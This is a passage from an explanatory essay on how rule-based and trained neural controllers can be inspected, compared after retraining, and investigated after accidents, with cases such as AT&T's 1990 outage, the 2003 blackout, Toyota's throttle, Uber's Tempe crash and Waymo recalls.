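Written programs and trained networks become hard to explain part by part for different reasons. Engineers create most of the coupling in a written program, and they can remove some of it, for instance by giving the tank code its own copy of `stop_level`. By default, nobody chooses how a trained network divides its task among its parts, but designers can encourage a division by restricting the network before training. In 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues described such a design in *Neural circuit policies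 enabling auditable autonomy*, where 19 control neurons with 253 connections steered a car within its lane. However, those neurons depended on 32 features from a separate, larger network that processed the camera images, and people couldn't inspect that network in the same way.

### Finding parts after training

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network has learned to divide its work among its parts. A common tool is the probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a fact from the network's activations. An engineer who suspects that the tank network treats a high price as a sign of rising demand could record its activations for a year and fit a probe that predicts the outflow half an hour later. Accurate predictions would not prove much, because the price is one of the network's inputs and the probe might just be picking it up from the activations. She would also have to change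 the activations that the probe relies on, while keeping the inputs the same, and see whether the pump speeds up.

Some of the most detailed results on trained policies come from games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. For each square, they fitted probes to the network's activations to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes revealed plans for moves still some way off. By altering the activations to represent a different plan, the researchers could steer the player's behaviour.

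*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) goes further and traces such plans to particular parts of a Sokoban network. Some of the network's channels (grids of activations laid over the board) each represent pushing a box in one direction. The weights between these channels extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. This explains the planning in terms of the network's parts, and a programmer would recognise the method as a search from both ends.

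The Sokoban research is good evidence that trained networks can have understandable parts. But the researchers describe their reverse engineering as partial, and Sokoban suits the approach unusually well. Its board has squares, its moves have four directions, and the network's channels have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew what to look for and where. A purification tower has no such grid to guide the search. Even if the tank network had equally clear parts, an engineer would have to find them again after every retraining, because the new weights may divide the work differently.

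### Copying the network into a tree

If a network can't be explained part by part, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it, which is a form of distillation. The simplest version records what the network does in many situations and fits a tree to the records. But a small mistake by the tree can bring the tank to a level it would never have reached under the network's control, and the records contain no examples of what to do there.

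Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama dealt with this in 2018 with a method called VIPER. They let the tree run the process, recorded what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, added those answers to the training data and fitted a new tree. They repeated this several times, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm, judged by the network's estimates of future reward. For the tank, a wrong pump speed at 94% would count for much more than one at 60%. The resulting trees were simple enough for formal proofs. The researchers proved that a tree balancing a pole on a moving cart was stable, and that another tree could never lose at a simplified version of the video game Pong.

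A tree has to approximate smooth behaviour with steps. The two-weight controller from earlier sets the pump to 0.8 times the percentage of the tank that is empty. A tree with eight leaves could divide the level into bands of 12.5 points and give one speed for each. The network's speed varies by 10 points within a band, so the tree is wrong by up to 5 points. With 64 leaves, the largest error falls to about 0.6 points. This works for one input, but dividing four inputs into eight bands each takes 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves, and the tree soon becomes as hard to survey as the network.

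More recently, to avoid this loss, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate a network. The tree can still perform worse than a network would, but an engineer can read the exact tree that training optimised.

High fidelity figures can also be misleading. Suppose a tree chooses the same pump speed as the network in 99% of logged situations. If the controller decides every five minutes, the two will still disagree about three times a day. Worse, the disagreements may cluster. If firefighting accounts for 0.1% of the log, a tree could disagree with the network throughout every fire and still match it 99.9% of the time. Chang and Khan had the same difficulty with PLC programs recovered from recordings. The programs did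 worst in the branches that the recordings had missed.

How the engineer uses the tree matters more than the percentage. If she installs it in place of the network, its branches are the actual reasons for what the pump does, and she gives up some performance to be able to read them. If the network still controls the pump, the tree describes a different controller that usually behaves similarly. An investigator who uses the tree to explain an overflow may then be looking at a case where the two differ.

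### A table of every case

A more thorough option for a network as small as the tank's is to list its output for every possible input. With 100 possible values for each of its four inputs, there are 100⁴ = 100 million cases. Each takes 4,416 multiplications, so a computer that does ten billion a second would finish in about 44 seconds. At one byte per output, the table would take up 100 megabytes.

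Such a table could miss odd behaviour between grid points, for instance at a level of 62.4%. The engineers can avoid this by rounding every measurement to one of the 100 values before it reaches the network. The table is then complete and could even replace the network.

The tank rules, like the tank network, can be written out as a table, but the controller also has to store whether the pump is running and how long ago it stopped. With 101 level readings (including one for "impossible"), 601 values for the seconds since the last stop, and two pump states, the table has 121,402 cases. A plant-sized program with thousands of variables can't be tabulated, so on this measure the tank network is easier to know completely than much of the rule-based logic now running in industry.

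The method quickly becomes impractical as controllers grow. With eight inputs instead of four, there are 10¹⁶ cases, and the same computer would need about 140 years. Some networks also have internal memory, which carries numbers over from one decision to the next, and 16 such numbers with 100 values each would multiply the size of the table by 10³². An engineer could tabulate only the internal states that actually occur, but she would first have to identify them.

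A table of single decisions also doesn't show where a series of them leads. The pump changes the level, and the new level affects the next decision. If the outflow can take 100 values at each of the twelve decisions in an hour, there are 10²⁴ possible sequences of outflows. A computer doesn't have to check each sequence, because the tank's condition at any moment consists of only the level and the pump speed, which have 10,000 combinations. It can mark every combination in which the tank overflows or runs dry, then every combination that could lead to a marked one in one step, and repeat this until it finds no more. The unmarked combinations are safe under any sequence of demands and prices that the engineers allowed for. Engineers have used related methods on collision-avoidance networks.

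The proof depends on a model of how the tank fills. Even the calibrated Darmstadt simulator was off by several percent on energy use, and an error of that size could lead engineers to label a dangerous combination safe. They can allow for the error by widening the range of possible next levels, but if they widen it too much, they will mark nearly every combination as dangerous.

Whether the full table counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants to know. The table shows what the pump would do in any given situation, so the operator can look up the next action. After an overflow, the investigator can find out whether a higher electricity price would have stopped the pump, and how much higher it would have had to be. She can also have a computer draw the table as coloured maps of two inputs at a time, and may spot a pattern, such as a sharp rise in pump speed above a certain price.

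But she has to find the patterns in the table herself, and reading all its entries at one per second would take more than three years. She can understand each entry without the others, and changing one leaves the rest as they were. In that sense the table divides into separate parts more cleanly than the six rules do, but it still explains less. If she asks why the pump stopped at 81%, rule 5 gives a threshold that also covers 82%, 85% and every other level up to 95%. The table lists the same answer separately for each of those levels, and she has to work out that they have something in common.

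## What an edit changes and what retraining changes

Suppose the 80% in rule 5 is again lowered to 75%, this time to leave more room at the top of the tank. An engineer who compares the old and new programs will see one altered line, from which she can tell that only refills between those two levels will change. She can also predict that, as a side effect, the pump will start about 14% more often at a steady outflow, because each refill now raises the level by 35 points instead of 40 (40 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.14).

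With the network, she would change 80 to 75 in the reward and train again. That edit is just as short, but the weights control the pump, and retraining will probably have changed all 4,545 of them. She can learn almost nothing about the pump's behavior by comparing the old and new weights. Swapping the positions of two units in the first hidden layer would change 138 numbers (each unit has four incoming weights, one offset and 64 outgoing weights), but the pump would behave exactly as before. Changing only the network's final offset would shift the pump's speed in every situation.

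So she has to compare what the two versions of the controller do. The usual measure is churn, the share of situations in which they choose different actions. *Launch and Iterate*, an early study of churn by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), addresses updates that change many of a model's predictions, some for better and some for worse, with little overall gain.

### Equal scores, different decisions

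For two versions A and B, and a situation x drawn at random from those the controller meets:

churn(A, B) = P[A(x) ≠ B(x)]

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that churn can't exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates. Two versions that are both right about a situation agree, so at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

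If a controller chooses the right action in 99% of situations both before and after an update, the two versions can disagree in up to 2% of situations, which happens if their mistakes never overlap. For a controller that decides once a second, or 86,400 times a day, the update could change up to 1,728 decisions a day while the score stayed at 99%. It could also change none, if both versions make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated and there are only two actions to choose from, the versions disagree in 1.98% of situations, or about 1,711 decisions a day, which is close to the maximum.

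A model with a better score can still make new mistakes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. In the best case, the new model corrects 1% of the cases and changes nothing else. In the worst case, it corrects all of the old model's errors, which are 10% of the cases, but gets wrong another 9% that the old model got right. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, warn that such reversals erode users' trust. An operator who has learned where the old controller was reliable may rely on the new one in cases it now gets wrong.

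The 2% ceiling assumes that each situation has one right action, but control problems often have several. Many pumping schedules would keep the tank between 40% and 80% at about the same cost. Two networks could both earn the best possible reward and still choose different speeds most of the time, so equal rewards don't limit churn. The definition of churn is also too strict for a variable-speed pump, because it counts a change from 37.0% to 37.1% as a different action. An engineer would have to choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

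### How much retraining changes

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy was almost identical across the runs, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but two of the classifiers disagreed on 16% of the test images on average, a third of the maximum that their error rates allow. On a second set of photographs, of familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Accuracy there was only 26%, so many of these disagreements were probably between two wrong answers. Still, the developers couldn't have told from the ordinary test which classifier would do best on the unusual photographs.

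Fixing the seed doesn't always make training repeatable. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed every random element of the training procedure for a smaller image classifier, repeated runs on an ordinary processor produced identical models. On graphics processors, which developers generally use for training, repeated runs produced models that classified 3.7% of images differently, because the hardware doesn't perform its calculations identically each time. A water works that wanted to reduce training-opacity by replaying a training run would therefore need hardware that repeats its calculations exactly, as well as the stored data.

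*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a reinforcement learning policy changes during training. It compared each of several networks learning Atari games with its own version from one update earlier, using situations recorded during play. A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of situations. More than 50 specialists, surveyed informally, had given a median estimate of 1,000 updates for a change of that size. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the actions after the score had stopped improving.

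A plant installs only the final version, so its operators never see these changes one by one. But the results suggest that the final version depends heavily on when training happens to stop. This is partly because the network often rates two actions almost equally, so a slight adjustment reverses their order. Churn fell when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the others.

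In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in its training, changed a single weight in the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The two networks reliably reached different solutions. Kwok and colleagues judged this mainly by blending the weights of the finished networks and checking how much worse the blends performed, which doesn't directly measure how many decisions changed. They also found that networks that had already been through a first round of training were orders of magnitude more stable than networks starting from random weights. An engineer who continues training from the old weights can therefore expect a smaller change than one who starts again, though the stability varied greatly between tasks.

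Control tasks are closer to what a plant would face. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for 18 simulated tasks, with ten seeds for each. Two standard methods produced policies that earned high rewards but differed greatly from run to run. In a task where the controller makes a simulated cheetah run, the cheetah started with a small hop under one controller, a walk under another, and a medium hop followed by a larger jump under a third.

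Such differences matter when a controller moves from simulation to a real robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some random seeds produced robot policies that turned a peg by dropping it above its hole and catching it again. The trick worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot, where the timing was less exact. The researchers trained several policies, added random errors to their movements in simulation, and picked the policy that coped best. They found that this test predicted real performance well.

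Measuring the differences on hardware is hard because even an unchanged controller gives varying results. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, reports that one seed of a controller scored 19 out of 50 while the other seeds scored 27 or 28, although all of them learned from the same demonstrations. The paper calls this weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the researchers noticed the poor seed only after seeing the results. The same trained controller also scored differently when it was tested again. An engineer with only ten trials of each version could easily mistake chance for an effect of retraining, or miss a real effect.

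These experiments cover images, games and robots, and mostly compare controllers trained from scratch. The rule-based equivalent is to have a second contractor write a new program from the same specification. The two programs would probably also behave differently in situations the specification leaves open. But someone who maintains a written program rarely has to start again to change one threshold.

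### Freezing, comparing and constraining

The simplest defence against churn is to freeze the weights. Engineers can also keep each version and return to an old one if an update goes badly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that European aviation guidance calls for developers to document how they produced each version, from the raw data to the installed model. If developers move a model to different hardware, they have to analyse which safety evidence to reassess, because the same weights can give slightly different results there.

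Freezing the controller works until the plant changes. A bigger pump or a new electricity tariff may eventually force an update, and then somebody has to find out how the new version differs from the old one. The water works could run both versions on a year of recorded situations, which gives 105,120 comparisons at one decision every five minutes. If the comparisons were independent and the true churn (the share of decisions on which the versions differ) were p, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁵¹²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 105,120, or 0.003%, so if the versions agree on every comparison, churn is unlikely to be higher than that.

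The calculation is too optimistic. Successive readings from a tank resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent ones. The recording also covers only situations that arose under the old controller, and decision trees fitted to a network's records have the same gap.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show how much even a perfect comparison can leave unresolved. They trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. All the networks learned from the same list of correct actions and differed only in their random seed. The researchers then checked every situation each network could reach, rather than a sample. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, while the other 18 sometimes or always failed.

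Gross and colleagues then tested five of the 82 networks on longer shifts. With six jobs, three of the five always finished, one had an 87.5% chance of finishing and one had a 50% chance. With seven jobs, one always finished and two never did. Churn among the five had been zero under the original conditions, and it gave no basis for choosing a network for a longer shift.

An engineer could compare both versions of the tank network completely by computing the table of all 100 million cases for each, which would take a minute and a half in total, and listing every changed action. At 2% churn, the list would have two million entries. She could map them to see whether they cluster at high prices or low levels, and test those regions further. The table would include cases that never occurred in the plant's records, but it would not cover a change in the plant itself, such as a leaking valve that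 makes the level respond differently to the same pump speed.

Developers can also limit churn during training. Cormier and colleagues push the new model's outputs towards the old one's. Adam and colleagues keep both models and combine their predictions. Hussing and colleagues address separate training runs that have no access to each other's results. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, a network estimates the future reward Q of each action, and the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

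Suppose one training run estimates the value of running the pump at 10.2 and of stopping it at 10.0, while another run estimates the reverse. At a temperature of 0.05, the first run's policy runs the pump 98% of the time and the second's 2%. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 55% and 45%. Hussing and colleagues prove that if the temperature rises in proportion to the disagreement between two runs, the difference between their policies stays below a chosen limit. Disagreement between runs can't be measured from a single run, so the method trains two estimators side by side and uses their disagreement instead.

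The method cut the difference between runs about a hundredfold, and with a moderate setting it did not reduce the reward. The strictest settings reduced the reward by about 5% with one training method and by more than 10% with the other. The policies' average actions also moved closer together, so the policies hadn't only become more random. But all the runs had the same task, whereas a water works normally retrains because something has changed. Some of the controller's decisions should then change, and a limit on churn restricts those changes along with the unwanted ones.

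Studies have reached different results on whether reducing churn during training hurts performance. Schaul and colleagues found that it sometimes did, because the constant changes helped the network try out different actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports better learning with less churn across a range of tasks.

Networks that always continue training from their old weights as conditions change can gradually lose the ability to learn, as more of their units stop responding. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), standard training eventually made the policy collapse on a simulated walking task in which the ground's slipperiness changes. Collecting more experience before each update delayed the collapse but didn't remove its cause. So a water works that updated its network every season might at some point have to start from scratch and accept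 the larger change that brings.

### One line in 114 telephone switches

Small edits to written code can also have large effects. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States broke down for nine hours. About half of the calls failed, according to *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990). Estimates of the number of failed calls range from more than 50 million to 70 million, the figure given in Sterling's *Crashing The System*.

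The cause was a software improvement that AT&T had loaded onto all 114 of its main switches the month before. Peter G. Neumann's *Cause of AT&T network failure* (1990) reproduces an explanation by Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development. When a switch had a problem, it signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls, spent a few seconds resetting itself and came back. Under the old software, it then sent a message that it was back, and the neighbours double-checked. The new software dropped that message to save time, and the neighbours instead treated the first call from the switch as the signal that it was working again.

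The fault appeared when a second call arrived while a neighbour was still updating its records. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper based on press reports and books, gives the faulty logic in outline. In simplified form it is:

```
CASE incoming message:
    IF sender is marked out of service THEN
        IF write buffer is empty THEN
            mark sender as in service
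        ELSE
            break
        END IF
    END IF
    process message and set up pointers
END CASE
do optional work
```

The programmer presumably meant `break` to leave only the inner test and continue with "process message". In the programming language C, it leaves the whole CASE block. The program therefore skipped setting up the pointers, which mark where to store data, and overwrote important information. The switch detected the damage and reset itself. When it came back, it sent out its own burst of calls that set off the same fault in neighbouring switches. The network recovered only after engineers reduced the message load.

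The fault produced very little churn because it occurred only when two messages arrived less than ten milliseconds apart from a switch that had just come back. The new software had passed extensive testing and then run for a month, including the busy Christmas season, without anyone noticing a problem. Replaying that month's traffic through the old and new versions would probably have revealed nothing either. An engineer who used churn to decide whether an update was safe would have approved this one, so the measure should weight each changed decision by how much harm it could do.

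Eight years later, AT&T had a similar failure on its data network. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that an upgrade to one switch exposed an unknown software flaw, which flooded the other 145 switches with false messages. The company's engineers had expected the switch's physical isolation to contain any problem.

### Where to look after a change

Edits and retraining don't reliably differ in how much behaviour they change. If an engineer rewrote rule 6 as "otherwise, run the pump", she would change what happens at every level between 40% and 80% whenever the pump is resting and its ten minutes are over. Briefly training a network further from its old weights might change far less. A local change in a program's text can also have wider effects, as it did for AT&T's customers.

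However, an edit does show engineers where to look. The faulty line at AT&T could take effect only when a message arrived from a switch that was marked out of service. A reviewer could have seen this from the code and asked what would happen if another message followed immediately. The reviewers and testers missed the fault, but they had only a small set of situations to consider, which they could have identified before running the program. After retraining, the new weights don't show which situations to check. The engineer knows why she retrained, but the controller's behavior may have changed in situations unrelated to that reason, so she has to test everywhere.

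An engineer can quickly test a network as small as the tank's on every input, and the resulting list of changed actions may be more reliable than her reasoning about an edit. The advantage of editing over retraining grows with the size of the controller, as long as the program keeps its parts separate. If dozens of modules can change `stop_level`, she may have to trace the effects of even a one-line edit through most of the code, or test the whole program as she would a retrained network.

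## What can be reconstructed after an accident

Suppose the tank overflows one night while the six rules are in charge. The investigator has four questions to answer:

1. What did the controller do?
2. Which part of it produced that action?
3. Why had people built that part that way?
4. What repair would prevent a repeat?

The log shows that the pump ran for five hours while the level reading stayed at exactly 62%, so the sensor had probably frozen. Rule 6 kept the pump running because 62% lies between the two thresholds, and rule 1 didn't apply because 62% is a possible reading. The engineer wrote rule 1 to catch sensors that give absurd readings and hadn't considered that one might get stuck. She can add a rule that stops the pump if the reading hasn't changed after ten minutes of pumping.

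Nobody could investigate the tank network quite so neatly. But investigators have found out a good deal about driverless cars, which combine learned parts with rules, and they have struggled with hand-written software too. This counts against the view, held by some people, that nobody can reconstruct what a learned controller did.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. Early that afternoon, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working without warning. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and shut down. The operators saw no alarms and discounted phone calls about worsening conditions. Although the software only informed the people who controlled the grid, it was ordinary code that programmers had written line by line.

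Investigators soon knew that the alarms had stopped, but finding out why took about eight weeks, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). A computer worm had been spreading that week, and GE Energy, which made the software, couldn't immediately rule it out. About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to go through roughly a million lines of alarm code in a system of four million lines.

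The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes access the same data with unlucky timing. For example, two processes adding alarms to a shared list might both find seven entries and write to slot eight, so one alarm is lost. If each entry also stores the position of the next one, badly timed writes can leave an entry pointing to itself, and a program that follows the list will loop forever. At FirstEnergy, two processes wrote to the same data structure at once, and the damage sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

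This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers eventually reproduced the failure in a laboratory, but they had to insert delays into the code while feeding it alarms. GE's customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. By the same arithmetic as for the year of tank decisions, the fault probably occurred less than once in a million hours, so an engineer who replayed typical traffic on a single machine might have waited more than a century to see it.

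Once the engineers had found the fault, which GE called a coding error, it was easy to explain. The programmers presumably meant only one process at a time to write to the data, but the code did not ensure this. GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities. If the patch makes each process wait until the other has finished writing, an engineer can show that the two cannot collide again, whatever the timing.

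The patch alone couldn't prevent another blackout, though. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations had decided or neglected to do, rather than to the alarm processor's failure. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall, and it had no alarm to tell operators that the alarm system had failed.

### Two inspections of Toyota's throttle

Investigators of Toyota's electronic throttle never agreed on what had happened. Between 2000 and 2010, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received 9,698 owner reports that experts classed as unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. The agency asked NASA whether the throttle's electronics could be the cause.

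NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes an unusually thorough code review. From April to August 2010, engineers with unrestricted access to Toyota's source code and designers examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry. They used model checking and tools that search for common programming errors. They found no software defect that would open the throttle by itself, but warned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

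Michael Barr, a software expert who later testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma court, said his team had found the malfunction that NASA had looked for without success. His statement, published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), describes it as one that opens the throttle without the driver and that no fail-safe reliably detects. An engineer's summary of his testimony, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, lists a possible stack overflow, in which a program's temporary data outgrows its space and overwrites other memory. It also describes a single task that both set the throttle angle and ran the cruise control. Barr's team argued that one corrupted bit could stop a task and leave the throttle stuck open.

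The two teams even disagreed about the hardware. NASA counted error correction, which repairs small faults in stored data, among the car's protections against corrupted memory. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's control board had no error correction. The two groups of experts drew opposite conclusions from code that any engineer with access could have read.

Even a complete list of defects wouldn't show whether any of them caused a particular crash. NASA found no way to capture the state of the software before an event, and the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored nothing from before a crash. The software refreshed most of its values at least every 16 milliseconds, so recording the last five seconds before a crash would have taken about 310 snapshots.

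Drivers' memories couldn't establish the cause either. Many reported that the brakes had hardly worked, although NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable them. Pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that assists them. Koopman (2014), an engineer critical of Toyota's design, says that holding the car then takes an average of about 175 pounds of force on the brake pedal. A driver who remembered useless brakes might therefore have had a stuck throttle, or might have been pressing the accelerator by mistake.

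The jury found against Toyota in October 2013, but the verdict didn't identify which code to change. In 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation had said that NHTSA was considering whether to require event data recorders and brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver brakes. Brake override can be added without knowing the cause, because it helps whether software, a sticking pedal or a floor mat is holding the throttle open. It doesn't help when the driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake.

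### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the car's recorded data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor readings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software had made of her:

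| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
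| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. When it finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed braking for one second. By then, the maximum braking the design permitted could not prevent the collision, and for that case the design called only for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown.

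The NTSB doesn't say which parts of the system were learned. The classifier almost certainly was, since developers of driverless cars generally train neural networks to recognise objects. The one-second delay, the braking limits and the discarding of earlier positions look like written rules, because the NTSB can state each exactly.

Investigators could also find out why the delay existed. Uber told them it had wanted to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The investigators found out much less about why the classifier failed. The NTSB says the system didn't classify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design didn't allow for. This explains why the software didn't assign her the goal of crossing the road. It is less convincing as a reason for classifying her as a vehicle, because the NTSB also says the system could classify people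 away from crosswalks as pedestrians and predict their paths from their speed.

As with the blackout, the software was not the only cause. An operator sat in the car to take over in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded in its final report that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for not addressing people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

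Uber removed the one-second delay, kept objects' earlier positions when their classification changed, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. An engineer can estimate the effect of some of these changes on paper. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking then, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph under the old limit on how quickly braking could build up, and at slightly over 20 mph under the new one. It actually hit her at 39 mph.

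Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when the car was still 88 metres away, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. However, this version contained other changes, so the test couldn't show which of them made the difference.

### School buses and flood water

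In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses, as the law requires, but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. It caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

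The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers had found the cause and developed a fix by the end of October. They were faster than GE's engineers, but the fault they were investigating kept recurring, which gave them many examples to compare. Police issued 12 citations for it, and there were no collisions.

Here too, it is unclear from the notice which components were learned. Predictions of what other drivers will do usually are, but the feature for making way may have been a written priority. The notice explains the feature's purpose but not why the new method classified a waiting car as being in the way. Waymo's repair, which didn't depend on the answer, changed the priorities so that staying put for a flashing school bus outranks making way, much as the tank's rule 2 outranks rule 4. All 3,067 affected cars received the update between 5 and 17 November, along with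 other changes to how they behaved around school buses.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an earlier update, and the Austin school district reported five incidents in November, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. A later case had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Investigators later added a 25 March incident to the same inquiry, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin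 school bus*. These failures look the same from outside the car, but a repair for one may not prevent another.

Waymo's next recall shows that a company can quickly learn what a car did but not publish an explanation. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if such flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted on 6 May, doesn't explain why the car didn't stop, and describes the final remedy as still in development. Waymo may well have known more than it wrote in the report.

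### Replaying a decision

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can reconstruct what a system with learned parts did. Investigators know how Uber's software classified the woman in Tempe, and when, to within a tenth of a second, but no one can say what the throttle software was doing before a particular Toyota crash. This is mostly because of what each vehicle recorded.

A network with frozen weights can be easier to replay than much written code. Suppose the tank network let the tank run dry one evening, and the log for 18:40 shows a level of 22%, an outflow of 9 litres per second, a pump speed of 10% and an electricity price of 45 cents. The investigator feeds these four numbers into the same version of the network, on the same type of hardware, and gets the same output as that evening, a new pump speed of 12%. If the network had internal memory or made random choices,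 she would also need a record of that memory or those choices.

She can then change one input at a time and see what happens. The results might look like this:

| Altered input | Logged value | Altered value | New pump speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 12% |
| Tank level | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| Outflow | 9 litres per second | 5 litres per second | 11% |
| Present pump speed | 10% | 50% | 13% |
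| Electricity price | 45 cents | 15 cents | 88% |

At a normal price, the network would have refilled the tank. By trying prices between 15 and 45 cents, she can find the price at which it would have started to slow the pump. Altering one input may have no visible effect if another would have slowed the pump anyway. With four inputs, she can guard against this by testing all 16 combinations of logged and altered values. Camera images contain far too many numbers to test every combination, so someone investigating a driverless car would have to alter whole objects, such as by removing the bicycle from the scene.

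The six rules are just as easy to replay, as long as the log includes whether the pump was running and when it last stopped. The alarm failure was so hard to reproduce because the result depended on the order in which processes ran within a few milliseconds, which a log of inputs doesn't capture. A learned controller can have the same problem if its network is part of a larger program. If one process is still updating the price when the network reads it, the network may calculate correctly from a wrong number. A replay will reveal this only if the log contains the number the network received.

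Replaying a single decision also doesn't show what would have happened next. When Uber reran the Tempe recording, the new software began to brake, but the recording came from a car that hadn't braked, so from then on the sensor data no longer matched what the car would have detected. Judging whether the woman would have lived therefore requires a calculation as well as the replay. A car travelling at 45 mph with about 78 metres to spare can stop by braking at an average of 2.6 m/s², well under half of the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, so the crash was probably avoidable with the new software.

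### What replay leaves unanswered

The altered inputs show that the high price changed the network's action at the tank, but not why the network responded to it so strongly. The designers may have given electricity costs too much weight in the reward, or the simulator may have included too few evenings with high prices. Interpretability methods might reveal which units carried the effect of the price, but the investigator would still need to know how training had produced that effect.

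She could test the explanation about expensive evenings by training new networks. Suppose the engineers train ten networks in the original simulator, each with a different random seed, and six let the tank run dry in the same situation. They then add more expensive evenings to the simulator and train another ten, and all of these refill the tank. This would be good evidence that the simulator was at fault. But four of the first ten also refilled the tank, despite training in the same faulty simulator. So the tank ran dry partly because the water works happened to use an unlucky seed, which nobody had a reason for choosing.

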